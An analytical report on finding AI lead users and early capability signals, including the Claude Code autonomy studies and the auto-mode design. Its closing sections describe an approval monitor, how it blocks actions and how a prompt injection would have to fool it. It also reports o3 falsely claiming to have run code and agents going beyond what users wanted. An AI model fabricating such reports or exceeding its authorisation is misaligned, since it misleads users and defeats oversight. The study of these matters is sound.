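These percentages do not apply to an AI service. A school class has about 22 members who all know one another, so 28 per cent of it is six interviews. The same share of a million accounts would be 280,000. A real chain would be far shorter, but only if the users know of each other. *Pyramiding 2.0* (2014) points out that the method requires each person to know someone who has more of the trait. Programmers who publish their agents often know one another by reputation, but nobody will name someone who works out a new use for a chatbot alone at home. The finding about visible traits is also a problem for studying misuse, because people have reason to hide what they can do.

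A chain may end at what Mäkinen and colleagues call a "lower peak", the most admired person in one circle, who has never heard of someone better in another. Starting several chains in different places reduces this risk, and running them at the same time shortens the project. Mäkinen and colleagues also switch methods when a chain stalls, for instance by advertising a problem and waiting for people with a solution to come forward. They describe this mixture as the way experienced searchers work, but do not claim that it beats a single method.

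A lead-user project based on pyramiding takes a skilled team of about four people roughly four months, according to a handbook cited in *Quick identification of lead user innovations via semantic analysis of web postings* (Kaulartz and von Hippel, 2018). The interviewers have to be experts because the people near the top of the pyramid expect to learn something in return. The interviewers also have to choose a trend before they start.

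### Reading online communities

Lead users often gather on specialist websites that anyone can read. Von Hippel describes how users of the statistical software Stata set up websites to share new tests. Staff from StataCorp, which sells the software, visited the sites, noted which tests many people wanted, and developed their own versions.

Netnography is the systematic study of online communities through their discussions. Researchers pick a community, read its discussions and judge members by what they have posted, which avoids relying on people's opinions of themselves. The reading takes a long time, so one shortcut is to start with the members who post most. Kaulartz and von Hippel report that when Belz and Baumbach examined the most active members of one online community, 22 per cent had lead-user traits, compared with 1.1 per cent in Lüthje's survey, though the two studies looked at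 different populations. Most of these active members were still not lead users, and a search confined to them would have missed any lead user who seldom posted.

Software can do some of the reading. In *Lead User Identification through Twitter* (2014), Pajo, Verhaegen and colleagues looked for lead users of camera lenses in Twitter data. Pajo's group later trained a program on Twitter users whom a questionnaire had already sorted into lead users and others. Such a program can read far more than a person can, but it will also learn the questionnaire's mistakes.

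### Semantic search of public posts

Kaulartz and von Hippel searched for users' inventions rather than for the users themselves. They tried this on kiteboarding, a sport in which a large kite pulls a rider on a board across the water. Earlier studies had found many inventors among kiteboarders, so finding no inventions would have suggested that the method was failing.

The researchers collected 234,017 English-language posts from 9,617 open websites, covering 1999 to 2018. A filter for words about inventing and solving problems cut these to 6,065. A stricter filter kept only posts in which people seemed to describe their own work, with "I" or "we" alongside words such as "invented" or "designed", and left 453. After each trial run, an expert read a hundred or more of the surviving posts and the analyst adjusted the filter. The expert then read all 453 and discarded duplicates, manufacturers'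 products and trivial changes, which left 26 inventions. (A "push away release mechanism" appears twice in the list, so there may be only 25.) Finally, the researchers checked how often people mentioned each invention online and searched for it on Google.

Five inventions changed the sport itself, for example by replacing the kite with a drone. Companies had brought at least 12, and perhaps 15, of the 26 to market. That share is impressive, probably in part because of hindsight. The search terms used to collect posts included "twin-tip", "hydrofoil" and "kite foiling", which kiteboarders had adopted because those inventions became popular. Someone searching in 1999 could not have known to include them, and an invention that never got a familiar name was harder to find.

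The search data provide rare evidence of lead time. Forum discussion of boards with an electric motor and a hydrofoil began to grow rapidly in the last quarter of 2015, and Google searches began to rise more than a year later, in the first quarter of 2017. The delay was shorter for some other inventions, including the drone. These dates may be unreliable, since the paper's own list dates the first mention of the electric hydrofoil to 2017.

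A search for "kiteboarding" or a similar general term would have missed more than half of the relevant posts, because people on a kiteboarding forum have no need to say what sport they mean. They write about a twisted "chickenloop", the part that connects the control bar to the harness. Even careful analysts misread such posts, and experts in the sport often told them that the posts were about something else entirely. More than 90 per cent of the material came from specialist forums and other niche sites, and two forums supplied about a quarter of it. Large sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Twitter contributed little. This pattern may be weaker for AI, but it is a reason to look beyond the biggest sites.

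The most serious weakness is that nobody can tell how much the search missed. Kaulartz and von Hippel stopped when they had found enough. They could read only open websites, so they could not see private groups or inventions that people kept to themselves.

Kaulartz and von Hippel estimate that one or two practised people could complete such a study in about a week, whereas a traditional project with four people working for four months takes around 70 person-weeks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pyramiding, because a traditional project of the kind 3M ran also turns what lead users know into a product concept and a business plan. Semantic search also doesn't require researchers to identify a trend in advance, which matters more for early warning than speed does. They choose a subject, collect what people say they have made, and only then ask which things are becoming popular. Researchers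 could now have a language model screen every post instead of relying on word filters, which should reduce the number of misses, though someone who knows the field would still have to check the results.

### Searching a provider's logs

A provider has records of what its users do, including those who never post anything. But it has too many conversations for staff to read, and reading them would intrude on people's privacy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool called Clio to address both problems.

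*CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description, such as what the user asked for, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions into clusters and drops those with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. A model summarises each remaining cluster, and a model then grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. The analyst sees each cluster's summary and size, but no conversations.

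Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations.

The rule that protects individuals also tends to hide rare users. Suppose lead users account for one conversation in a thousand. A sample of 250,000 conversations would then contain 250 of theirs. If these were spread evenly over 25 new practices, each practice would have ten conversations, and with a minimum of 50 none would appear under its own name. A provider could draw a sample a hundred times larger and find 1,000 conversations for each practice, but a practice would still be hidden if only a dozen people used it and the minimum number of accounts was higher than that.

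According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company intends to raise these minimums substantially. It had given privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to attack the data from the trial. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Higher minimums will make both such links and new practices harder to find. Researchers could compensate by narrowing the sample before clustering, perhaps to conversations in which people connect the model to unusual tools, so that lead users make up more of the sample.

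The trial also left out Anthropic's business customers and, like OpenAI's measure of heavy use, everyone who reaches the models through their own software. Each study drew a separate random sample from one period, so the researchers could not follow the same accounts from month to month. They could in principle repeat a study to learn whether a practice had become more common, but they could not tell whether the people who started it were also among the first to adopt the next one.

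Summaries can mislead as well as conceal. A model that must answer a question about every conversation will give an answer even when none applies, so asking what went wrong will produce problems in conversations that went well. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it suspected a badly worded question had distorted them. The outside groups had first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read. But people in WildChat use AI more casually than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data.

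A provider can catch some of these errors by comparing the model's descriptions with automatic records. When Anthropic had a model classify sessions with its programming tool, the records showed code changes in more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. This kind of check works for actions that are recorded automatically, but there is no comparable record of whether a user was ahead of everyone else.

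It is also hard to know how private the summaries are. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that identifying details could remain in them if several safeguards failed together. *CLIOPATRA* and *CanaryBench* (2026) both test for leaks from summaries of this kind. *Urania* (2025) offers a stricter alternative based on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing a single record barely changes the output. This guarantee conflicts with the search for rare users because it has to obscure any practice that appears in only one or two conversations.

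Outside researchers face a further restriction when they study misuse. Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described violations of its rules, but it removed or edited those that described how users got around its safeguards, so outsiders can learn what people tried to do but not the new techniques they used. These changes affected less than 5 per cent of the clusters and conversations in each study. The decision is reasonable, since publishing the methods would help others copy them.

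Most researchers have no such arrangement with a provider. They can use public collections such as WildChat, the clusters Anthropic released from the three studies, and whatever else the companies choose to publish, which is often research on the companies' own questions.

### False alarms among a million accounts

When lead users are rare, even a good filter will mostly flag people who aren't lead users. For example, a service might have 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to lead users. A filter catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other accounts. Researchers then interview every flagged user and accept as lead users 90 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the others.

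| Stage | Lead users | Others | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| After the filter | 800 | 19,980 | 4% |
| After the interviews | 720 | 999 | 42% |

The filter correctly classifies 98 per cent of ordinary users, but there are 999 ordinary users for every lead user. Reducing false alarms therefore improves precision more than catching more lead users does. If the filter caught all 1,000 lead users, its precision would rise only to 5 per cent. If it caught half of them but wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent of ordinary users, precision would be 20 per cent, and the researchers would have about 2,500 people to interview instead of 20,780.

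One person would need about six years to conduct 20,780 half-hour interviews. A large provider might manage it, since Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports that nearly 81,000 people took part in an interview study of Claude users. Other researchers rarely need every lead user. To find 30, they could interview flagged accounts at random and expect to stop after about 870 interviews. Without the filter, they would need more than 33,000.

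The 42 per cent figure holds only if people who fool the filter are no more likely than others to fool the interviewer. This is doubtful if the filter and the interview both rely on what people say about themselves, because someone who exaggerates in a questionnaire will probably exaggerate in conversation. If 20 per cent of the false hits passed the interview, precision would fall to 15 per cent. Asking to see what a person has built would help more than asking further questions.

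People can also refuse to take part, and those who misuse a model have the most reason to. If half of the 800 lead users declined while everyone else agreed, the interviews would include 360 lead users and 999 others, a precision of 26 per cent. Those who declined would include many of the people a misuse study most needs to find.

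## Capabilities that users reported before developers did

Finding skilled users is worth the trouble only if they discover things before other people do. Four cases are documented well enough to compare when a user first reported an ability, when a developer or academic first published on it, and when it came into wide use. The comparison is biased towards users, because a user can post a discovery the same evening, while a company may know of an ability for months without publishing anything.

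### Solving problems in steps

The best-known case dates from 2020, when people could use OpenAI's language model GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the model wrote the story. OpenAI had reported in its paper on GPT-3 that the model failed most multiplication problems. According to *Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, players of the game and other early users found a way around this in July 2020. They set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through a problem one step at a time, and the model could then solve problems that it failed when asked directly.

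Gwern explains the gain with arithmetic. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 90 per cent of the time solves the whole problem 59 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Getting the same improvement from size alone might take a model more than ten times as large. Gwern also speculates that GPT-3 did not work in steps by default because people rarely write out every step in the kind of text it had learned to imitate. Its only working memory was the text it had already written, so when it answered at once, it had no earlier steps to work from.

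*You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early forum post, describes how much effort this took. Its author wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, and got it to split the job into two steps, taking the first number off the list and adding it to a running total. The author then ran a separate copy of the game for each step. The copy that kept the total made mistakes with large sums, and the author almost quit several times. A reader who tried the same opening got a muddled answer.

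Academics published on the method later. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2021 paper on "scratchpads" for intermediate steps. Labourdette, in *The machine that writes to itself*, dates the better-known work at Google to January 2022. The Google team gave a model a few examples with the steps written out, and its performance on calculation and logic problems rose sharply. A few months later, researchers at Google and the University of Tokyo found that adding a sentence such as "let's think step by step" was enough to improve performance. The method became known as chain of thought.

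The players were about 18 months ahead of Google's paper. By 2023, Gwern reports, developers routinely trained models on worked reasoning of this kind. Gwern was one of the enthusiasts and has some stake in the story, but the forum post supports it. The company behind AI Dungeon also used the idea. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* describes putting a "reason" between the input and the output in each example the company gave GPT-3.

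Yet the early warning did little good. The players had discussed the method openly, but Gwern says that academic groups rediscovered it, which suggests that they hadn't learned it from the players. An outsider in 2020 would have had to pick this claim out of many excited posts about GPT-3, some of which described results that other people couldn't reproduce. Google's researchers measured the effect, which gave people who had never seen the forums a reason to believe it was real.

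### Locating photographs

In April 2025, users seemed to discover that ChatGPT could work out where a photograph was taken from the image alone. BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025) described this as a viral trend on 17 April, soon after OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models.

OpenAI had published tests of its models' ability to locate photos about 19 months before the 2025 craze, and most users only brought the ability more attention. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (September 2023), written for an earlier model, describes tests on public image sets and warns of the risk to people who do not want to be found. It concludes that the model generally could not narrow a location further than the right city. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* traces the craze to an example in OpenAI's own announcement, and adds that TechCrunch found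 o3 not much better at the task than GPT-4o, an older model.

*28th April 2025* (Willison, 2025) describes a test by Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a picture comes from. Patterson won three of the five rounds he played against o3, but o3 had the higher total score because its guesses in the other two were so close to the true location. He also planted false GPS coordinates in the image files. o3 rejected coordinates in suburban Bangkok for a scene in the Andes, so it was not simply reading the location from the file. Five rounds are very few, but Patterson compared o3 with a strong human player, while OpenAI's published test concerned naming cities.

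### Naming the author of a text

The clearest case from 2026 came from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who privately tests each new model by giving it passages from her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. Piper (2026) reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words about a television series. The model also named her from a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Earlier models had generally given wrong answers, often flattering ones. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) dates her first public post to 17 April.

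Piper tested her result more carefully than most people who post such findings. She used a private mode with memory off, asked a friend to repeat the test on his computer, and ran it again through the API. She also tested the limits of the ability and found that the model could not name friends of hers who had published little under their own names, though it sometimes named other people from the same circle.

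Others tried it on themselves. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, got the same result a day later, though he calls himself a very minor figure on the internet. By 29 April, FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) had quoted Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, whom the model had identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel.

Seven months after Piper's post, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured this ability properly in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They used 15,136 reviews that researchers had written anonymously for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, and the team had access because one member had helped run the conference. Without web access or a list of candidates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55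 per cent of the time. It also gave the username behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. On public texts, when it stated a confidence of 25 per cent or more, it was right 87 per cent of the time.

These results fit Piper's account well, including its limits. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer for 92 per cent of stories by authors it had rated very familiar, but for fewer than 2 per cent of texts by people it had rated unknown. Desai and colleagues tested later models than Piper did, so their results confirm the kind of ability she reported but do not show how often Opus 4.7 would have succeeded.

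Others had reported similar capabilities before Piper. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) had shown in February that an agent with internet access could match pseudonymous accounts to real people, and one of the paper's authors worked at Anthropic. That method needed the web or a pool of candidates, while Piper's needed only a paragraph. Users had also told similar stories about the base model of GPT-4, the version that OpenAI had not yet trained to act as an assistant. When the engineer Eric Drexler used it to help with his writing, the character it was playing kept insisting that Drexler had written the text. These earlier stories had fewer controls and attracted less notice.

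Piper expects the same thing to happen to people who write less, and thinks it happened to her early because she has spent her adult life writing on the internet. In von Hippel's terms, she was ahead of the trend, but selecting users by hours of use or programming skill would have missed her.

### Recognising text written by AI

Desai and colleagues describe another case, which began in May 2026, when people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it. Many people mocked the magazine for this, with some reason, since earlier research had found that general models were worse than specialised detectors at identifying AI-written text.

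That research was going out of date. In September, the testing company Vals AI found that two new models were competitive with commercial detectors. In November, Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts, the same share as the detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one human document out of 9,687. They conclude that Granta was a few months early.

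This gives Granta too much credit. On a smaller sample in the same study, GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, was right about who wrote the prose 75 per cent of the time, which is far too unreliable for accusing a writer. Granta could not have learned how accurate its model was from one answer about one story. It relied on an ability before anyone had shown it to be reliable, which does not count as discovering it.

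| Ability | First user report | First publication by a developer or academic | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in steps | July 2020 | 2021; Google's paper in January 2022 | Standard in training by 2023 |
| Locating a photograph | Viral by April 2025 | September 2023 | April 2025 |
| Naming an author from one text, without searching | 17 April 2026, with scattered earlier stories | November 2026 (with searching, February 2026) | Not known |
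| Recognising AI text as well as a detector does | May 2026, in use but untested | September 2026 | Not known |

"Wide use" is unknown for both abilities from 2026 because most published reports describe people testing a model on their own writing, not how many people now use one to identify other anonymous writers.

### Why users find abilities that tests miss

Users try things for their own reasons, and some have material that a test team lacks. Piper had unpublished writing whose author she knew for certain. AI Dungeon's players were playing a game in which it was natural to invent a character who explains things patiently.

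Suppose one person in 10,000 has both the material to reveal a model's ability and the knowledge to recognise it. A random group of fifty testers has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a person, while a million users would include about a hundred. The advantage comes from differences among users, so a million people asking for help with similar emails would add little.

A developer can get some of this variety before release by recruiting testers. OpenAI gave GPT-4V to more than a thousand early testers over three months, sampled what they asked, and used the results to refine its tests. A separate trial with blind and low-vision people began with nearly 200 testers and grew to 16,000. These testers reported that the model made mistakes confidently, such as listing a menu item that did not exist. Many also asked for descriptions of people's faces, which raised privacy questions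 that OpenAI had to work through.

Ethan Mollick, who studied under von Hippel, argues on his blog, One Useful Thing, that models contain "latent expertise", knowledge picked up in training that nobody has listed, and that experts are the best people to draw it out. They can quickly tell whether an answer in their field is good, and they know how to explain the job. Experimenting also takes them little extra effort because they are doing the work anyway, a point Mollick takes from von Hippel. He concludes that AI laboratories do not know what they have built or which tasks it suits best.

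Mollick's main example is tutoring. A short request for a tutor produced one that lectured and assumed too much. He knew what good tutors do, so he could write instructions that fixed this. Google later compared a version of his prompt with a model it had trained for education and found similar performance on most measures.

This is good evidence that experts get more out of a model, but weaker evidence that they discover unexpected abilities, since Google was already building a model for teaching and plainly knew that tutoring was possible. The prompt also spread slowly. Mollick writes that for every student who uses it, tens of thousands just ask for a simple explanation. An expert's method is more likely to reach everyone when developers build it into the model, as they did with working in steps. Something similar may have happened with o3. Zvi, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, quotes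 a user who thought that good prompting could already have achieved much of o3's improvement with its predecessor, o1, though hardly anyone would have gone to that trouble every time.

Writers on AI safety forums have made a different argument, based on how scientists study animals. Jane Goodall spent years living near wild chimpanzees and recording whatever they did. An observer in the field may see behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, although a controlled experiment gives firmer answers to the question it was designed to address. These writers argue that experiments would probably have uncovered the same facts eventually, but that the delay matters with AI.

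According to the same argument, most tests give a chat model a specified task, and training for chat makes models reluctant to offer bold guesses. Some abilities therefore appear mainly in open-ended use, such as when a model continues a person's draft. Recognising the author was one of the main examples, and the later measurements support it. The argument includes the concession that current tests can measure a danger well once somebody has identified it.

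The comparison with Goodall is too generous to most users, because she documented ordinary behaviour as well as surprises, while they tend to post only what surprises them. Piper's approach was closer to fieldwork because she gave each new model the same kind of test and knew that earlier models had failed it.

Open-ended observation can also begin before a model's public release. The research group Transluce generated more than a thousand conversations with a pre-release version of o3, some written by people and some by AI agents, and used software to search them for surprises. Zvi reports that the group found 71 conversations in which the model falsely claimed to have run code on its own laptop. Users complained of similar fabrications after the release.

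### What laboratories see before anyone else

Users can discover abilities only in models they can use. In April 2026, while Piper was testing Opus 4.7, Anthropic was withholding a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. SFist reported that the reason was the model's skill at breaking into computers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic was studying the model's offensive skills through a programme called Project Glasswing before making it widely available. They describe models of this kind as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting security flaws.

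In July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious attack on HAWK. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. Nobody watching the most skilled users of public models could have seen Mythos Preview do this.

This limit matters most for the most dangerous abilities. If a developer finds one and holds the model back, users cannot find it first. Users can be first to report only the abilities that developers overlooked, misjudged or chose not to mention. But developers misjudge abilities fairly often. Zvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that o3's skill with tools had "really surprised" him, although he had known intellectually that it was coming.

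Outside evaluators with early access fall between users and developers. METR said it had relatively little time to test o3, and Zvi thinks METR's results probably understate what the model could do.

Developers can also make an ability harder to study after users have found it. Stevens's follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that the next model, Opus 4.8, refused much more often to identify authors and never identified him. One reader welcomed the protection for dissidents but disliked losing a way to investigate a worrying ability. The reader wanted Anthropic to run such tests itself and publish the overall results.

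### How many user reports were wrong

Neither Gwern nor Desai and colleagues counted how many user claims of surprising abilities proved false. Desai and colleagues tested abilities that were already attracting attention, rather than a sample of user claims. The famous successes do not show how many claims were false, just as a list of successful scientific instruments would not show how many user inventions failed.

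The individual cases show how users can misjudge what a model can do. One reader of the early GPT-3 post warned that the most popular examples would be those that best hid how much work the human was doing. The model may also have information that the user has forgotten about. In another 2025 post, *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison found that he had to turn off ChatGPT's memory because the model otherwise used his earlier conversations as clues. A reader who tried Piper's test first got the names of writers listed in his account settings. After he deleted the list, the model repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper".

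Researchers have to guard against the same mistake. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *User awareness in frontier models* that agent software such as Claude Code lets the model read the user's email address. Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code quote that address while attributing a text to the account's owner, and they ran nearly all their tests another way.

People can also be right about an ability but wrong about its cause. Another of Piper's readers suggested that the model might name her because she was known for playing this guessing game, rather than because it recognised her style. That would explain some of her results but not those of McArdle or Stevens. The model's explanations did not help. One was that a film Piper had reviewed was a famous favourite in effective altruism, the charitable movement she is associated with, but she does not believe that it is.

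Failed attempts to repeat a finding can be hard to interpret. A reader of Stevens's follow-up recalled that half of those who tried the test had found that Claude could identify people by their style, and half had found that it couldn't. If success depends on how much a person has published, both groups were probably reporting accurately, though such a split would normally count against a claim. Opus 4.8 also gave inconsistent results. It identified one well-known blogger from 500 words, but on a later occasion he had to persuade it for four turns before it would guess, and his name was not among its first twenty guesses.

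## Agent users whose habits later became standard

A user can also be ahead of others in how they work with a model whose abilities are already well known, because most people use only part of what models can do. OpenAI calls this gap the capability overhang. In OpenAI's January 2026 report, power users used seven times as much reasoning as typical users in total, and almost three times as much per message. This implies that power users send perhaps two and a half times as many messages and also get more work out of each one.

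The sevenfold figure compares users with one another, so it does not measure the overhang itself. Even the power user may be far from the limit of what the model can do. OpenAI's average employee gets 15 times as much reasoning from ChatGPT as the typical Plus user, although a few extreme users can raise an average much more than a median. OpenAI's report defines the overhang by how typical people use AI tools, while its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it by the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Measuring how much reasoning people use helps mainly with the first definition.

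OpenAI reports that 19 per cent of people who used ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large companies, in a given month had never tried data analysis, and 14 per cent had never tried reasoning. It also found that people in different countries used search, voice and image generation at fairly similar rates, but the leading countries used agents and other advanced tools two to four times as much per person as the median country. It is therefore sensible to look among agent users for people who work differently from everyone else.

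### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) examines what people let an agent do without them. Its most detailed figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each change or command unless the user told it to go ahead without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40 per cent.

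Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counts a turn as running from when the agent starts working to when it stops. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but interruptions could rise with automatic approval even if nobody watched more closely, because someone who approves each action can reject a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run uninterrupted.

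In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 that threshold had risen to 45 minutes. The increase was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, and the company takes this as a sign that its models could already work alone for longer than people let them. The lack of jumps is only limited evidence for this, because the figures are seven-day averages and users may take a while to change models.

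The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds over the same months, and turn lengths below the longest 1 per cent also hardly changed in nearly all cases. By the time of the study, turn length had changed greatly in a small minority of uses but not in the rest.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. If the newcomers never ran long turns, doubling the number of turns would halve the share that were long, and the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand would fall even if established users changed nothing. Growth in the autumn would have held this figure down in the same way, so established users may have lengthened their turns faster than the published curve suggests. An early-warning measure based on such a figure needs to separate new accounts from old ones, or an influx of beginners could hide the trend.

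### Whether people changed or the cautious ones left

The study compares people with different amounts of experience, so its results could appear even if no individual user changed. Its main text mentions no correction for users who stopped using the agent. Suppose 1,000 people start using it. Two hundred are relaxed and approve everything in 60 per cent of their sessions, and 800 are careful and do so in 10 per cent. Together they average 20 per cent. If 60 of the relaxed users and 40 of the careful ones reach 750 sessions, those 100 people will average 40 per cent, even though nobody's habits have changed.

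Some sorting of this kind is likely. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Someone who lets the agent run unattended can start a second session while it works and will reach 750 sooner. The "most experienced" users in this study are therefore the heaviest users, who may have been unusual from the start.

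The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If trust grows with use, today's beginners will be twice as likely to approve everything after some months of practice. If careful people tend to leave or use the agent less, the habit may never become common among occasional users. Anthropic could find out which is true by following the same accounts from their first session to their 750th, since it can link one user's Claude Code sessions.

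Figures from Anthropic's own staff help a little because they cover one workforce over time. Between August and December 2025, staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people delegate more as results improve. But the model and the product were also improving during those months, so practice may have contributed little to the change.

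### From switching checks off to automatic checks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 25 per cent of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. This figure cannot be compared with the February figures to identify a trend, because the earlier study reported the share of sessions with full automatic approval at each level of experience, while the June figure covers all users and counts only sessions that started in one mode.

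Users' rules for the agent are better evidence that the habit was spreading. A user can allow certain commands in advance so that the agent no longer asks about them. By June, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written such rules, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of the rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything, such as any program written in Python.

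Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode for users who were tired of approving the agent's actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of prompts and stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Users who wanted fewer prompts had two other options. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which it can do little damage, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new thing they wanted the agent to do. Or they could use a setting with "dangerously" in its name, which turned off every prompt.

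Auto mode replaces the person who approves each action with a second model. The agent can freely read files and edit those in its own project. Before it does anything riskier, such as running a command or fetching a web page, the second model decides whether the user has in effect authorised the action. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reviews only the actions the first one blocked. If both block an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must ask the user.

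Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March as a trial for some business customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most subscriptions. Anthropic extended it to every plan on 25 September, according to *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (2026), a beginners' guide by the Taiwanese programmer timwei. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

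When the autonomy study appeared, a reader might have predicted that by the end of 2026 most people would stop approving each action of their programming agents, and that most would run them with no checks at all. The first prediction has probably come true for Claude Code, though we can't tell from a default setting how many people keep it. Judging by the published figures, the second has not. Anthropic still offers the unchecked mode, but its *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated machines. Experienced users' habits were a good guide to the need for fewer interruptions, but not to how developers would meet it. This fits von Hippel's theory, which treats lead users mainly as forecasters of needs.

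With all checks off, an attacker who hides a malicious instruction in a web page only has to fool the agent, whereas in auto mode the attacker also has to get past a second model. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

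The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not hurt them, so they were probably less careful than they would be with their own files. Auto mode also did worse on harder cases. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it let through 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic described auto mode as a large improvement for people who had switched the checks off, and arguably a step back for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

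An outsider who took the February study as a warning had a useful lead time of five weeks before Anthropic released auto mode and almost six months before it became the default. But the warning probably did not depend on experienced users. Beginners already approved everything in a fifth of their sessions, and the 93 per cent approval rate was an average over users in general. A random sample of accounts would have shown that people found the prompts tiresome. Experienced users did add some useful information about how far the habit might go.

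### The developer's part in the spread

Once Anthropic made auto mode the default, automatic approval was bound to become common, because a default also applies to people who never chose it. An observer who had predicted this would partly have been predicting one company's decision. That decision was itself a response to users. Anthropic justified it by citing the approval rate, which had reached 97 per cent, and the number of people who were writing broad rules or bypassing the prompts. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to switch off the checks.

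The steady growth in broad rules before August suggests that the habit would have kept spreading without the new default. Comparing customers could show how much the default added. Between 14 August and late September, large companies and pay-per-use customers still had to turn auto mode on themselves, while most subscribers got it automatically. If many in the first group turned it on, demand explains a good part of the spread. The comparison would be imperfect because a large company's administrators may decide for its staff.

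Developers sometimes give agents more autonomy than their users want. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes a 1 July release in which the agent could continue on its own if the user didn't answer its request for direction within 60 seconds. Alders, a programmer, calls this a "misfeature". Someone who saw agents working through unanswered questions that month could easily have mistaken the product change for a new habit among users.

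OpenAI has also adopted a similar replacement for human approval. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of the company's programming agent, Codex, that passes the final decision to a separate reviewing agent. This makes it less likely that only Anthropic's customers wanted such a replacement, though competitors also copy each other.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its team, treats user behaviour as his main source of ideas. The newsletter Product Tapas, summarising an interview with him, reports that people were already telling Claude not to write code yet, so he spent half an hour building a mode in which the agent only plans. Stellar Moments, another summary of his interviews, reports that users were also keeping files of notes for the model to read, which led to Claude Code's standard file for this purpose. Both examples show a developer learning from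 its users, but Cherny was recalling only features that Anthropic built.

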